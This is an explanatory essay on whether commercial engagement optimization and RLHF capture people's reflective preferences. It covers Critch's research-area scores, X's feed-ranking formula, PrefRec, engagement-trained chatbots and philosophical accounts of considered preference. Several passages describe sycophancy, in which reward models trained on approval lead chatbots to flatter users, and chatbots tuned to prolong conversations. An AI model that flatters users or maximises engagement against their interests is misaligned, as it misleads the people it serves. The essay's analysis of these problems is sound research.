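# Commercial engagement optimization and research on people's reflective preferences

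## What is the dispute about?

Preference learning is the part of AI research that uses data to infer what people want, in a form that can guide an AI system's actions. The data may be purchases, clicks, star ratings, corrections to a draft, or a choice between two answers to the same question. Companies already do something similar on an enormous scale with recommender systems, software that predicts how a user will respond to items such as videos, posts or products, and then chooses or orders what the user sees. These systems mostly use data on engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time, shares, replies and return visits.

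Developers of chatbots collect judgements more directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the chatbot's outputs, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The reward model can then score outputs nobody has looked at, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its outputs score highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues, was an early demonstration of the method.

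Some people argue that preference learning needs no help from researchers outside industry, since companies have far more data and a strong incentive to use it. Others answer that clicks and ratings differ from what people would want if they had thought about it, and that very few researchers work on how to learn these reflective preferences.

### Revealed, stated and reflective preferences

The argument depends on which sense of "want" is meant. For example, a man opens a video app to learn how to adjust a bicycle brake and watches an eight-minute clip about it. The app then plays a clip of two pundits arguing about a referee, and he watches similar clips for eighty minutes.

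A revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to someone based on what they choose or do. Judging by what he watched this evening, the man prefers videos of referee arguments to videos about brake repair by ten to one, so a recommender system that learns from viewing time will show him more referee arguments tomorrow.

A stated preference is what someone says they want when asked. For example, an app may ask a user what he would like to see more of, and he quickly taps "how-to videos." His answer may be accurate, or he may have chosen it because it sounded the most respectable or was the first option.

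A reflective preference, or considered preference, is what someone would want after adequate information and thought. Suppose the man looks at a month of his own viewing, notices that he sleeps badly after the late nights, and talks it over with his wife. He might decide that he does want the football, because he and his brother talk about it every Sunday, but half an hour of it and nothing after ten. The viewing log did not contain that answer and neither did the card. (How much information and thought is "adequate" is a question on which philosophers disagree.)

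Hindsight judgements, which are people's evaluations of a choice or an answer once they know how it turned out, are easier to collect. The app could ask the man at noon whether last night's session was worth it. His reply would be evidence about his reflective preference, though he can know that he is tired without having worked out what he would rather have done.

Chatbots raise the same problem. Suppose the man asks one whether he should put his savings into a bicycle repair shop, sees two replies, and picks the encouraging one. A reward model that learns from many choices like his will score encouragement highly. The likely result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. If the shop closes within a year, he may well prefer the other reply in hindsight.

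More data may not settle this. A man who loves referee clips might watch eighty minutes of them, and so might a man who wishes he could stop. If a thousand more evenings of the same log would still fit both men, the problem is identifiability, which is whether the available kind of data could single out one answer even in unlimited quantity.

### Critch's scores

Andrew Critch, who in 2020 was a research scientist at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), stated the sceptical view bluntly. He had spent two years working with David Krueger on ARCHES, a report that relates twenty-nine AI research directions to existential risk, according to CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020). In November 2020, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch gave each of ten existing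 research areas a score out of ten.

He defines existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally grave as human extinction. He distinguishes this from alignment, which he defines as getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Each area received one score for its helpfulness to existential safety, one for its educational value to a researcher who cares about it, and three for neglect: in 2015, in 2020, and as a forecast for 2030.

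| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness (reliability when conditions change) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (theory of decision and agency) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
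| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning and robustness tie for the lowest helpfulness score. Preference learning alone has the lowest neglect score for 2020, and its educational value is rated 4/10. The stated reason for its neglect scores is that it has "always been crucial to the advertising industry", so it has not lacked work and probably won't in the future.

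Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and adds that he reached them with essentially no deference to other researchers' judgement. They record one informed person's view, and nobody should read the difference between a 1 and a 3 as a measurement. What he meant by them matters more than the exact numbers. Neglect, in his usage, has nothing to do with how much attention or "buzz" a topic receives. It compares the technical progress in an area with the progress he thinks the area needs. (The usual term is neglectedness: how little adequate work a problem receives, compared with what it needs.)

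Under that definition, the score depends partly on what is needed, so two people can agree about every published result and still give very different scores. Someone who thinks AI systems need only predict reasonably well what users will buy or click should score preference learning near zero, while someone who thinks the systems need to know what users would want on reflection could score it at eight.

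The fall from 5/10 to 1/10 in five years is also a little odd if advertising explains it, because advertisers needed preference learning just as much in 2015. Progress may have accumulated, but Critch points to the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. Researchers in that field usually speak of reward learning, because the system learns about people in the form of a reward function. Critch thinks recent interest in reward learning followed from interest in reinforcement learning generally, and he expects that if a new paradigm takes over, preference learning for that paradigm will soon follow. This claim about how AI research develops could hold even if advertisers contributed little to it.

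### Two arguments that are easy to run together

Critch bases preference learning's neglect scores on his view that industry will do the work anyway. He gives it 1/10 for helpfulness because he thinks its most likely use is to model consumers "just well enough to create products they want to use" or advertisements they want to click on, so progress gets products out sooner. He makes the same point about alignment research as a whole, which he says speeds up the deployment of powerful systems and leaves society less time to agree on treaties about them. He scored each area on the likely uses of its results and did not assume that a contributor's work would go only into safety projects.

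The two complaints, that outside research is redundant and that it speeds up deployment, are in tension. If companies would do the same work at the same time anyway, an outside researcher's contribution hardly speeds anything up, and so does hardly any harm. Both complaints can hold if outside work changes a product's release date but not its eventual quality. Critch says nearly this about robustness research in a reply to Christiano, arguing that progress mostly moves deployment a bit earlier. Christiano had suggested that developers weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, in which case better techniques would also make products more reliable.

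The second complaint reflects a wider worry, which was about half of Critch's motivation for the post. Alignment research usually considers one person and one AI system, while he expects the hardest risks to come from many people and many systems interacting. On that view, even a perfect method for learning one user's preferences would leave most of the problem unsolved. He expects preference learning and alignment to succeed, much as he came to expect in 2011 that deep learning would take off and create a need for safety work. This time he expects the success to create a need for work on how aligned systems fit into society.

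Several commenters objected to this part. Christiano described what he called a direct path to impact. If developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, the systems are less likely to competently do something no one wants. Daniel Filan argued that alignment solutions look necessary but not sufficient for existential safety. Both objections are about how much alignment is worth, regardless of who does the research.

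### The question about reflection

A shorter comment under Critch's post is more relevant to the dispute over clicks. William_S asked whether Critch's scepticism extends to modelling long-term preferences, or preferences on reflection, a research direction "that isn't yet a research area". He described it as close to a direction in ARCHES called "AI-assisted deliberation". No reply from Critch appears beneath the comment.

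Critch scored only areas where groups were already working and writing up results, and he deliberately left out "directions" in which research might go. If William_S was right that learning reflective preferences was only a direction in 2020, then the 1/10 and the three neglect scores do not cover it, and people who cite them against research on reflective preferences are misapplying them.

William_S did not present this as a refutation, though. He thought that a system able to capture preferences on reflection could help to solve many of the other problems on the list. He guessed that work on fairness and on group decisions would need to include preference learning, since there is probably no simple formula for people's exact ideas of fairness. He also said he could accept that the necessary progress would come by default, because of other incentives, so he left open whether industry will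 eventually work on reflective preferences.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for his *Alignment Newsletter*, defended work on the specification problem, which he called very close to preference learning. The problem is how to provide a training signal that gives an AI system an incentive to behave as one wants. Possible answers include learning from comparisons, imitation and learning from corrections. Shah argued that this should matter even to Critch, whose main hope for technical research is that it will show in advance that society's demands on AI companies are feasible. Such demands tend to be vague, for example that a system be fair. Engineers can sort behaviours by whether they meet the demand, train the system on the difference, and use robustness research to check that the training still works in new situations. Shah expected this to work within a decade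 for a demand such as requiring that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

The reply defends RLHF and its relatives well, but it supports research on reflective preferences less than it may seem to. Of the six papers Critch had listed as examples of preference learning, Shah counted four as clear work on the specification problem. The one he said he was less excited about was *On the feasibility of learning, rather than assuming, human biases for reward inference*, of which he was the first author. Judging by its subject, that paper is the closest of the six to the case of the man with the video app, because it asks how to infer what people want when their behaviour is systematically biased. The specification problem begins after someone has settled which behaviour is desirable, but what the man would want from his evenings is still unsettled at that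 point.

In his newsletter summary, Shah said his main disagreement with Critch was about the relative size of the risks. He read Critch's post as claiming that existing incentives for preference learning and robustness are strong enough that people mostly don't need to worry about them, while governance will be much harder. Shah rejected at least that ranking. He allowed that the two might agree about the incentives, since he had put the risk of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment (systems that are not even trying to do what people want) at 10% without special effort from people concerned with the long-term future, and strong incentives were his main reason for not going higher. In that case they would differ mainly over whether governance will be adequate by default, which Shah was much more optimistic about. His 10% is a personal estimate, like Critch's scores, but it shows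 that someone can believe the incentives are strong and still think they leave a 10% chance of catastrophe.

### The redundancy argument in four premises

Critch's first complaint, in the general form in which people use it against outside research, runs as follows.

1. Industry already learns people's preferences at scale.
2. What industry learns is close enough to what alignment needs.
3. If a gap remains, commercial incentives will close it.
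4. So work by outside researchers changes little.

Critch does not lay the argument out this way, and he is not committed to all of it. He asserts premise 1, and his forecast of 0/10 for 2030 and his remark about future paradigms roughly amount to premise 3. He never defends premise 2, and his own wording counts against it, because a company that models people just well enough to sell them things may not know what is good for them. When he explains the educational value of preference learning, he says that a machine will probably need to understand what "good for you" means in order to do good things for you.

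A critic has to refute both premise 2 and premise 3, because if premise 2 is true there is no gap to close, and if it is false a defender can still rely on premise 3. Premise 4 follows from the first three only with a further assumption about timing and access. Companies might close the gap years after it began to matter, or close it inside products that nobody else can inspect. Outside work could then change a good deal even if the first three premises are true.

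William_S's question challenges premise 2, as does any evidence that engagement departs from what users say they want or that approval ratings reward flattery. Identifiability is a more serious problem for premise 2, because if behaviour cannot identify a person's reflective preference, the size of industry's datasets is no longer an advantage. It also weakens premise 3, at least for companies that plan to collect more of the same data.

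A commenter with the username Nisan made an objection that counts against premise 3, in reply to Critch's claim that alignment research is at best unhelpful to existential safety because it speeds up deployment. Nisan would believe that claim if alignment were so easy that products which passed a company's internal review and did not immediately trigger lawsuits would be aligned enough not to end the world. Nisan did not think it was that easy, and concluded that alignment would take special effort because "the free market might not give it to us". Shah's specification problem is relevant to premise 4 because outside researchers can work on it by starting from what the public demands of companies rather than from what customers will pay for.

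The deployment argument does not depend on any of the four premises. Even if premises 2 and 3 both fail, so that companies are not learning reflective preferences and are not going to, Critch could still hold that a better method would mainly make products more attractive and bring them out sooner. Anyone recommending the research has to answer both this argument and the redundancy argument.

Nobody in the thread disputes premise 1, and it is hard to dispute as a claim about quantity. But "learns preferences" is a loose description. A system can predict very accurately that the man will watch another referee clip without estimating whether he will be glad he did.

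## What do commercial systems learn about their users?

We can judge premise 1 by following one request through a real system. The social network X (formerly Twitter) is a good choice because it publishes much of the code behind "For You", the feed users see when they open the app. It released the first version of this code in March 2023 and a rebuilt one in January 2026, with updates in May and August.

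### From candidates to a ranked feed

A platform can't run its best model on every post for every user, so it begins with candidate selection, a low-compute search for posts that might be suitable. X (2026) describes two sources of candidates in its current system. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is a search of the rest of the platform with two neural networks. One turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put the previous version's pool at about 1,700 posts per request. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

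Next, a model adapted from Grok-1, a language model released by X's sister company xAI, uses the user's engagement history to estimate fifteen probabilities for each remaining post. Eleven are for signs of interest: liking the post, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, clicking, opening the author's profile, watching the video, enlarging the photo, lingering, and following the author. The other four are for pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. Engineers no longer write rules about what makes a post relevant, so the model infers this from the user's past behavior.

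The system then combines the predictions into one number:

Score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + w₁₅ × P(action 15)

Each w is a weight, positive for actions such as liking and negative for actions such as blocking. After some adjustments, for example to stop one author from filling the screen, the posts with the highest scores go into the feed.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe estimating the probabilities as a forecasting task and setting the weights as a judgement by the platform. X can check a forecast against what the user does next, but it can't use behaviour logs to establish that a reply is worth 27 likes, the ratio in 2023, when a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0 and gave a quote the same value. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40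 раз*, reported that copying a post's link now counts forty times as much as a like. Platforms often adjust such weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, and they may do so without having learned anything new about users.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose the app has two clips for the man who wanted to fix his brakes, and for each it predicts clicks, shares and his answer to "Was this worth your time?"

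| | Weight | Referee argument | Brake repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Predicted chance of a share | 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| **Score from clicks and shares** | | **0.50** | **0.35** |
| Predicted chance of "worth my time" | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **Score with the survey answer** | | **0.65** | **0.70** |

The referee video ranks first if the system counts only clicks and shares. Including the man's survey answer puts the brake video first if that answer has a weight above 0.375, even though the predictions about his behaviour stay the same. Below that weight, he would still get the referee video even if the company predicted his answer perfectly.

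None of the fifteen predictions in X's published list is of a survey answer, though some other platforms use survey answers. The "not interested" button comes closest, since pressing it is a deliberate statement about the feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's article, predicted negative feedback had a high weight in the 2023 formula, so a user could improve the feed by spending a little time giving negative feedback.

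Adding the predictions together is also a choice, because in a sum, enough of one response makes up for the lack of another. If the predicted chance of a share for the referee clip rose from 0.04 to 0.06, its total would be 0.75 and it would return to the top, even though the man would be no more likely to call it worth his time. Li and Gao studied this property in a simulation of the 2023 ranker, which they calibrated to posts about the 2024 US election. They compared posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility websites, and tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three quarters of these sets shifted exposure towards the low-credibility posts. A rule that held down a post's whole score until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better than any of them. Li and Gao treat replies and quotes as more thoughtful than likes and reposts, which is open to doubt because a furious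 reply takes effort too, and their result comes from simulated users. But the arithmetic applies to any such sum, so a company that adds a better signal to its formula must also decide whether the other signals can outweigh it.

### What an A/B test can settle

Companies test many of these choices on live users. In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to the current version or a changed one and compares what the two groups do over the following days or weeks. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck is an effect of the change.

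Detecting a small effect takes a very large experiment. Suppose that 62.0% of users with the old weights return within a month, compared with 62.3% of users with the new ones (these numbers are also invented). With 500,000 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone would typically move it, is about 0.1 percentage points, so the company can be fairly sure that the new weights brought people back. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 2.2 points, which is too large to distinguish the effect from chance. Few university researchers can run the larger experiment, while a large platform can run many like it at once.

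A/B tests are the strongest part of the case for premise 1. They measure what a change causes, which answers the objection that companies only observe correlations. But they measure only the outcome the company chose to record. The company could have asked the same two groups whether they were glad of the time they spent, and the statistics would have worked the same way.

The logs are not a fully neutral record, because they contain users' responses to posts that an earlier version of the system selected. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes a loop in which people's behaviour becomes training data for the algorithm, which determines what they see, which in turn affects their behaviour. To show how strong this effect can be, Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists and the site ranked the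 songs by earlier downloads. A few songs became dominant, the winners differed between identical copies of the site, and the songs' quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted their popularity poorly. The download counts from each copy therefore reflected the site's earlier rankings as well as people's taste.

### Training a recommender for return visits

A formula that scores one post at a time does not capture slow effects well. If the man opens the app more often in March than in February, no single clip from February is obviously responsible. Reinforcement learning suits this problem because it adds up reward over a long series of actions, but someone has to decide how much reward to give each recommendation.

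*PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning that reward from comparisons between behaviour histories. Most of the researchers were at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore or the video company Kuaishou. A "teacher" marks the better of two histories, without having to explain which clip made the difference. A reward model then learns to score every recommendation so that the scores in the better history tend to add up to more. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the recommender to score highly, as it does a chatbot in RLHF.

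The paper cites ChatGPT as a success of this approach, but it uses "preferences" differently, to mean orderings of behaviour histories by how well they serve retention. In the experiments, the teacher that produced these orderings was a short program, and nobody consulted the users. The program divided the number of requests in each session by that user's average and rounded down, up to a maximum of five, so a session of 50 requests by someone who averages 20 scored 2. It scored the frequency of visits in a similar way and ranked the history with the larger total higher.

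The data covered more than 25 million recommendations to about 100,000 users of a large short-video platform over several months. Xue and colleagues had the program compare histories from 20,000 pairs of users. PrefRec beat the best of seven other training methods by 21% on session depth, 55% on visit frequency and 30% on a mixture of both. These are offline estimates, made by reweighting the recorded histories of held-out users to approximate how a new recommender would have done, and they are weaker evidence than an A/B test. The evaluation also used the same session scores that the program used to pick the winner of each pair. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can learn a long-term criterion from comparisons, but they provide no evidence about whether the criterion is a good one.

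The paper treats rising activity as a sign that a user is satisfied. If the man with the video app decided to cut his viewing from eighty minutes to thirty and stuck to it, the program would rate his new history as worse than his old one. A teacher who had heard the man's own account of his month could instead rate the new history as better, and the rest of the training procedure would stay the same.

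### Learning from judgements of chatbots

Chatbot developers usually start from something closer to an opinion: comparison labels, the records of which of two replies people preferred. To turn many such labels into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives reply A the score rA and reply B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

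If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that someone prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73%. With equal scores it is 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labels as well as possible. PrefRec uses the same formula but replaces the score of a single reply with the total reward over a whole history.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 73%, so a high score means that people would probably choose this reply over the others, but all of them could be bad. The formula also doesn't include when or how someone judged the replies, so a label from a person who skimmed both in ten seconds counts the same as one from a person who followed the advice for a year.

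Paid labellers are slow and expensive, so companies also use their customers' ratings and behaviour. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button rates a single reply rather than comparing two, and a developer can train a model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up. People who press the button are a self-selected minority, and they press it before they know how the advice turned out. They may also reward flattery, which is one source of sycophancy. Live conversations supply far more data. A developer can record whether the user asked for another version, carried on or left, and automatically turn each event into a label. These labels cost little to collect but are ambiguous, because a user who leaves after one reply may have found it useless or may have got exactly what they needed.

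Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters (and has no connection with Berkeley's CHAI), provided the clearest early demonstration of the effects of training on such labels. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used automatic labels from users' conversations to train a reward model to predict which replies would keep people engaged. At each turn, the chatbot, built on the six-billion-parameter language model GPT-J, wrote several candidate replies, and the reward model filtered out the low-scoring ones. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, this raised average conversation length by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

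Those are very large effects for a method that only chooses among replies the chatbot could already write. But they are the company's own figures, and "up to" describes the best version it tried. The paper's goal was to make chatbots engaging, and by that standard it succeeded, but its two measures could not show whether users were glad of the longer conversations.

In a later study on the same app, Lu, Liusie and colleagues (2024) ran thirty days of A/B tests. They reported in *Blending Is All You Need* that a mixture of three moderately sized models could match or outperform the much larger ChatGPT in keeping users engaged. By then the company was using live engagement to judge which chatbot was better.

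### Engagement and approval are different targets

Learning what people approve of may not teach a model what they engage with. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (September 2026) tested a closely related question. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. Popular questions attract more votes of every kind, so they ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question and sorted the ranks into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models from four families (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama) to write an answer for each level.

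Another model scored all the answers on logic (how explicitly they argue), affect (how much they appeal to emotions and values) and expression (how vivid and memorable the wording is). When generating answers for higher engagement, the language models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among the real answers, explicit logic had a weak negative association with votes, while affect and expression had stronger positive ones.

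Zhang and colleagues trained a simple predictor to guess an answer's level from its scores, then tested whether it transferred between AI-written and real answers. When it was trained and tested on AI-written answers, the correlation between predicted and actual level was 0.95. When it was trained on AI-written answers and tested on real ones, the correlation was -0.07, and it picked the most popular of four answers 25% of the time, the same as chance. A predictor trained on real answers and tested on AI-written ones did much better, with a correlation of 0.76. Language models asked to rank the real answers directly did little better than the predictor trained on AI-written answers. Claude's correlation was 0.18, and those of the other three models were at or below zero.

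In the study, "AI preference" means what a language model, under instruction, treats as likely to draw engagement, which may not match what its developers rewarded in training. The findings are associations, so they do not show that adding emotion to an answer would win it votes. Ranking answers within a question also leaves some distortions in place, since earlier answers have more time to collect votes.

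In the human part of the study, one hundred people compared AI-written answers with matched real ones and said which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the plain AI answers in 60% of comparisons, even though they judged the real answer more human in 93%. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so the response to one may have influenced the response to the other. Still, a style that was not associated with votes on the platforms did fairly well when people compared two answers side by side, which is how comparison labels for chatbots are made.

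So "industry learns people's preferences" can mean that it learns several different things. X predicts fifteen user actions and chooses how to weigh them, PrefRec's program ranked histories by retention, Chai rewarded conversations that kept going, and a typical reward model predicts which of two replies a labeller will pick. A company can be excellent at one of these and poor at another, so a defender of premise 2 has to say which one is close enough to what alignment needs.

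### What alignment researchers can use

If someone found a good measure of what people want on reflection, they could act on it using mostly existing methods. Bradley-Terry reward models can learn from any comparisons people make, including those made in hindsight. A ranker that predicts many responses separately can add another, as happened with the invented survey answer. A considered judgement about one's viewing is likely to cover a whole month, and PrefRec offers a way to distribute that judgement over thousands of individual recommendations. Companies have also learned from experience how to train on sparse and delayed signals and how to detect small effects in large populations.

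Outsiders can access some of this. Xue and colleagues put samples of their data and their code online, and X's May 2026 release includes a small trained version of its model that anyone can run, in an archive of about three gigabytes. Li and Gao checked their simulator against the actual view counts of 18,884 posts. It gave the average low-credibility post 0.37 times the exposure of the average high-credibility one, compared with 0.33 on the platform, so published code can support fairly realistic experiments.

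Outside researchers still have only partial access to these systems. In the 2025 version of X's code, Bekavac and Mayer found thirteen places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release leaves out, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published its ranking weights, but Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the company is withholding the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers cannot learn to evade them. X also hasn't released the full records of what users saw and did. An outside researcher can design a better question for the man with the video app, but would need the platform's consent to change the feeds of a million people for a month and then ask them that question.

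## What is a reflective preference?

Even with the platform's consent, the researcher would have to decide what to ask. According to Premise 2, what industry learns is close enough to what alignment needs, but nobody can judge this without knowing what alignment needs. Philosophers have defined the "adequate information and thought" behind a reflective preference in several ways, and their definitions can lead to different conclusions even about how a person should spend an evening.

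Suppose a nurse watches baking videos for an hour every night after a twelve-hour shift. When a friend asks, she says she should be reading a history of Portugal instead. On Sunday she looks back over the week and is glad she rested. Her behaviour suggests that she prefers the videos, her answer to her friend suggests that she prefers the book, and her hindsight judgement favours the videos, or at least rest.

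### Five accounts of what she really wants

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a teaching summary from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, gives his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving, so as to understand it, without taking the drug. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. In a passage quoted in Pomona College's course notes, Frankfurt writes that such an addict can meaningfully describe what moves him as "a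 force other than his own".

If the nurse lies there wishing that her desire to read would win, she is a mild version of the unwilling addict, and her reflective preference is to read. But "I should be reading" may express no such wish. She may be repeating what her mother used to say about television. Frankfurt's distinction suggests a better question than "What would you like to see more of?", namely which of her wants she wants to act on. It doesn't guarantee a good answer, because a second-order volition can be as ill-informed or as second-hand as any other desire. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires, so their position doesn't explain why they should have more authority. (Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, so he didn't need them to settle what would be good for her.)

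The economist John Harsanyi put more weight on information. In his 1977 essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, he distinguished manifest preferences, which a person's behaviour shows, from true preferences, which the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind that favours rational choice. He wanted to allow that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, while keeping a principle he called preference autonomy: in deciding what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

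According to Harsanyi, false beliefs, careless logic and strong emotion can distort a manifest preference. The nurse's choice of videos seems free of all three. Her stated wish may rest on a false belief, such as that an hour of rest is wasted or that she would take in much about Portugal at eleven at night. By Harsanyi's test, the videos could well be her true preference, in which case a platform that replaced her viewing history with her stated wish would serve her worse. Her tiredness complicates this, because a tired person is not in the best state for rational choice. But if the test is what she would want when rested, it removes her reason for resting.

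Ideal-adviser theories avoid this problem by separating the person who judges from the person who lives with the result. Richard Brandt had connected a person's good to what she would desire if fully informed. Peter Railton, in 1986, asked instead what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. A fully informed nurse has no reason to read the history of Portugal, since she already knows everything in it, but she may well advise her actual self to read it. The adviser still has to be a version of the nurse. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that tying someone's good to her own motivations, even hypothetical ones, is attractive because it is otherwise unclear why she should care about that good.

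The adviser also knows what years of each habit would be like. If the nurse would find reading a slog for the first six weeks and love it from then on, the adviser would recommend the book. The nurse is sincere when she says on Sunday that she is glad, but she is comparing her week with evenings she remembers, and she has never been a keen reader. The adviser can therefore disagree with her hindsight as well as her behaviour.

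Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these theories as a bird's-eye view of one's possible lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, on the forum LessWrong, outlines Sobel's argument in terms of whether the adviser has lived the lives she is comparing. If she hasn't, she may not know what they are like, because some things can only be learned through experience. If she lives them one after another, she brings memories of the earlier lives to the later ones and doesn't experience them as the actual person would. For example, after a lifetime of reading history, she would no longer find the first chapter a slog. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she ends up with several verdicts from different standpoints, which may not agree. Murphy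 (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Gwern replies that the argument has to assume that the ideal judge never errs, and that judges following any other moral theory could err too. A commenter, torekp, suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable. Both replies save the theory by making it less precise. That matters little when the adviser is comparing two ways to spend an hour, but much more when the question is how someone should live.

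In a passage quoted in another comment under Gwern's post, David Enoch asks why anyone should idealize at all. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the watch is meant to track a time that doesn't depend on it. But if the nurse's wanting something is what makes it good for her, her desires have nothing to track, and it is unclear why anyone should correct them first. Sobel, who is sympathetic to desire-based theories despite his 1994 argument, later answered that people care about their options as they really are, so a desire based on an accurate picture better expresses what they care about.

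John Rawls proposed reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a way to work out principles of justice, and other writers have borrowed it for personal choices. A person starts from her considered judgements, leaving out any she made while upset, frightened or unsure, and looks for principles that fit them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, she may revise either, and she keeps revising until they agree. The nurse might hold that free time should improve her, and also that resting on Tuesday, after a patient died, was exactly right. She might then decide to read on her days off and rest after shifts. She would have formed this policy by thinking about the conflict, and did not hold it on Monday, even secretly.

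Rawls allowed that further thought could upset a reflective equilibrium. Nagaraj (2025) points out in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"* that this causes trouble for economists who want to use such an equilibrium as a measure of welfare. The paper he discusses proposes that AI could help people reach decisions that match their deeply held values and need no further reflection, and its definition rules out later regret. Nagaraj thinks this is too extreme. A seventy-year-old may, after more experience, reject a choice he had endorsed on reflection, and somebody then has to decide whether the earlier endorsement or the later reappraisal counts.

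Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed an initial goal for a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky starts with a man who wants a diamond and picks box A, mistakenly thinking the diamond is there. It is in box B, so in one sense the man wants box B. The AI would extend this idea to everyone, working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. It would act only where the results largely agree. Extrapolated volition is an account of one person's reflective preferences, while coherent extrapolated volition is a collective standard. This collective standard would probably imply nothing about the nurse's evening, except perhaps that the AI should leave it to her. Yudkowsky also worried about "distance", his term for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person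 who supposedly holds it.

### The case for sticking to what people choose

All these accounts allow someone to set aside what a person does, which many economists distrust. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economic theories are about choices, so only evidence about choices can confirm or refute them. In standard economics, calling an option better for someone means only that she would choose it. They think it is a therapist's job to ask whether the option would make her happier or whether she ought to want something else.

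Their position is less crude than "people want whatever they click on". In a model of temptation that they published in 2001, people choose between menus as well as between the items on them. If the nurse would rather face an evening with only the book available than an evening with both, then

{book} ≻ {book, videos}

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Someone who expected simply to pick the best item would have no reason to want a shorter menu, so this choice reveals that the videos tempt her. She could make it by paying for an app that blocks videos after nine o'clock. She hasn't, and a defender of revealed preference may conclude that she doesn't much mind. That inference is only as good as her options, though. If she has never heard of such an app, her failure to buy one is not evidence of anything.

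Another argument for treating what people choose as their preference is political. Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that people who claim to know someone's "real" self can use that claim to justify ignoring or oppressing the actual person. A committee that thinks books are good for people could easily claim that the nurse prefers the book on reflection and quote her own words as proof.

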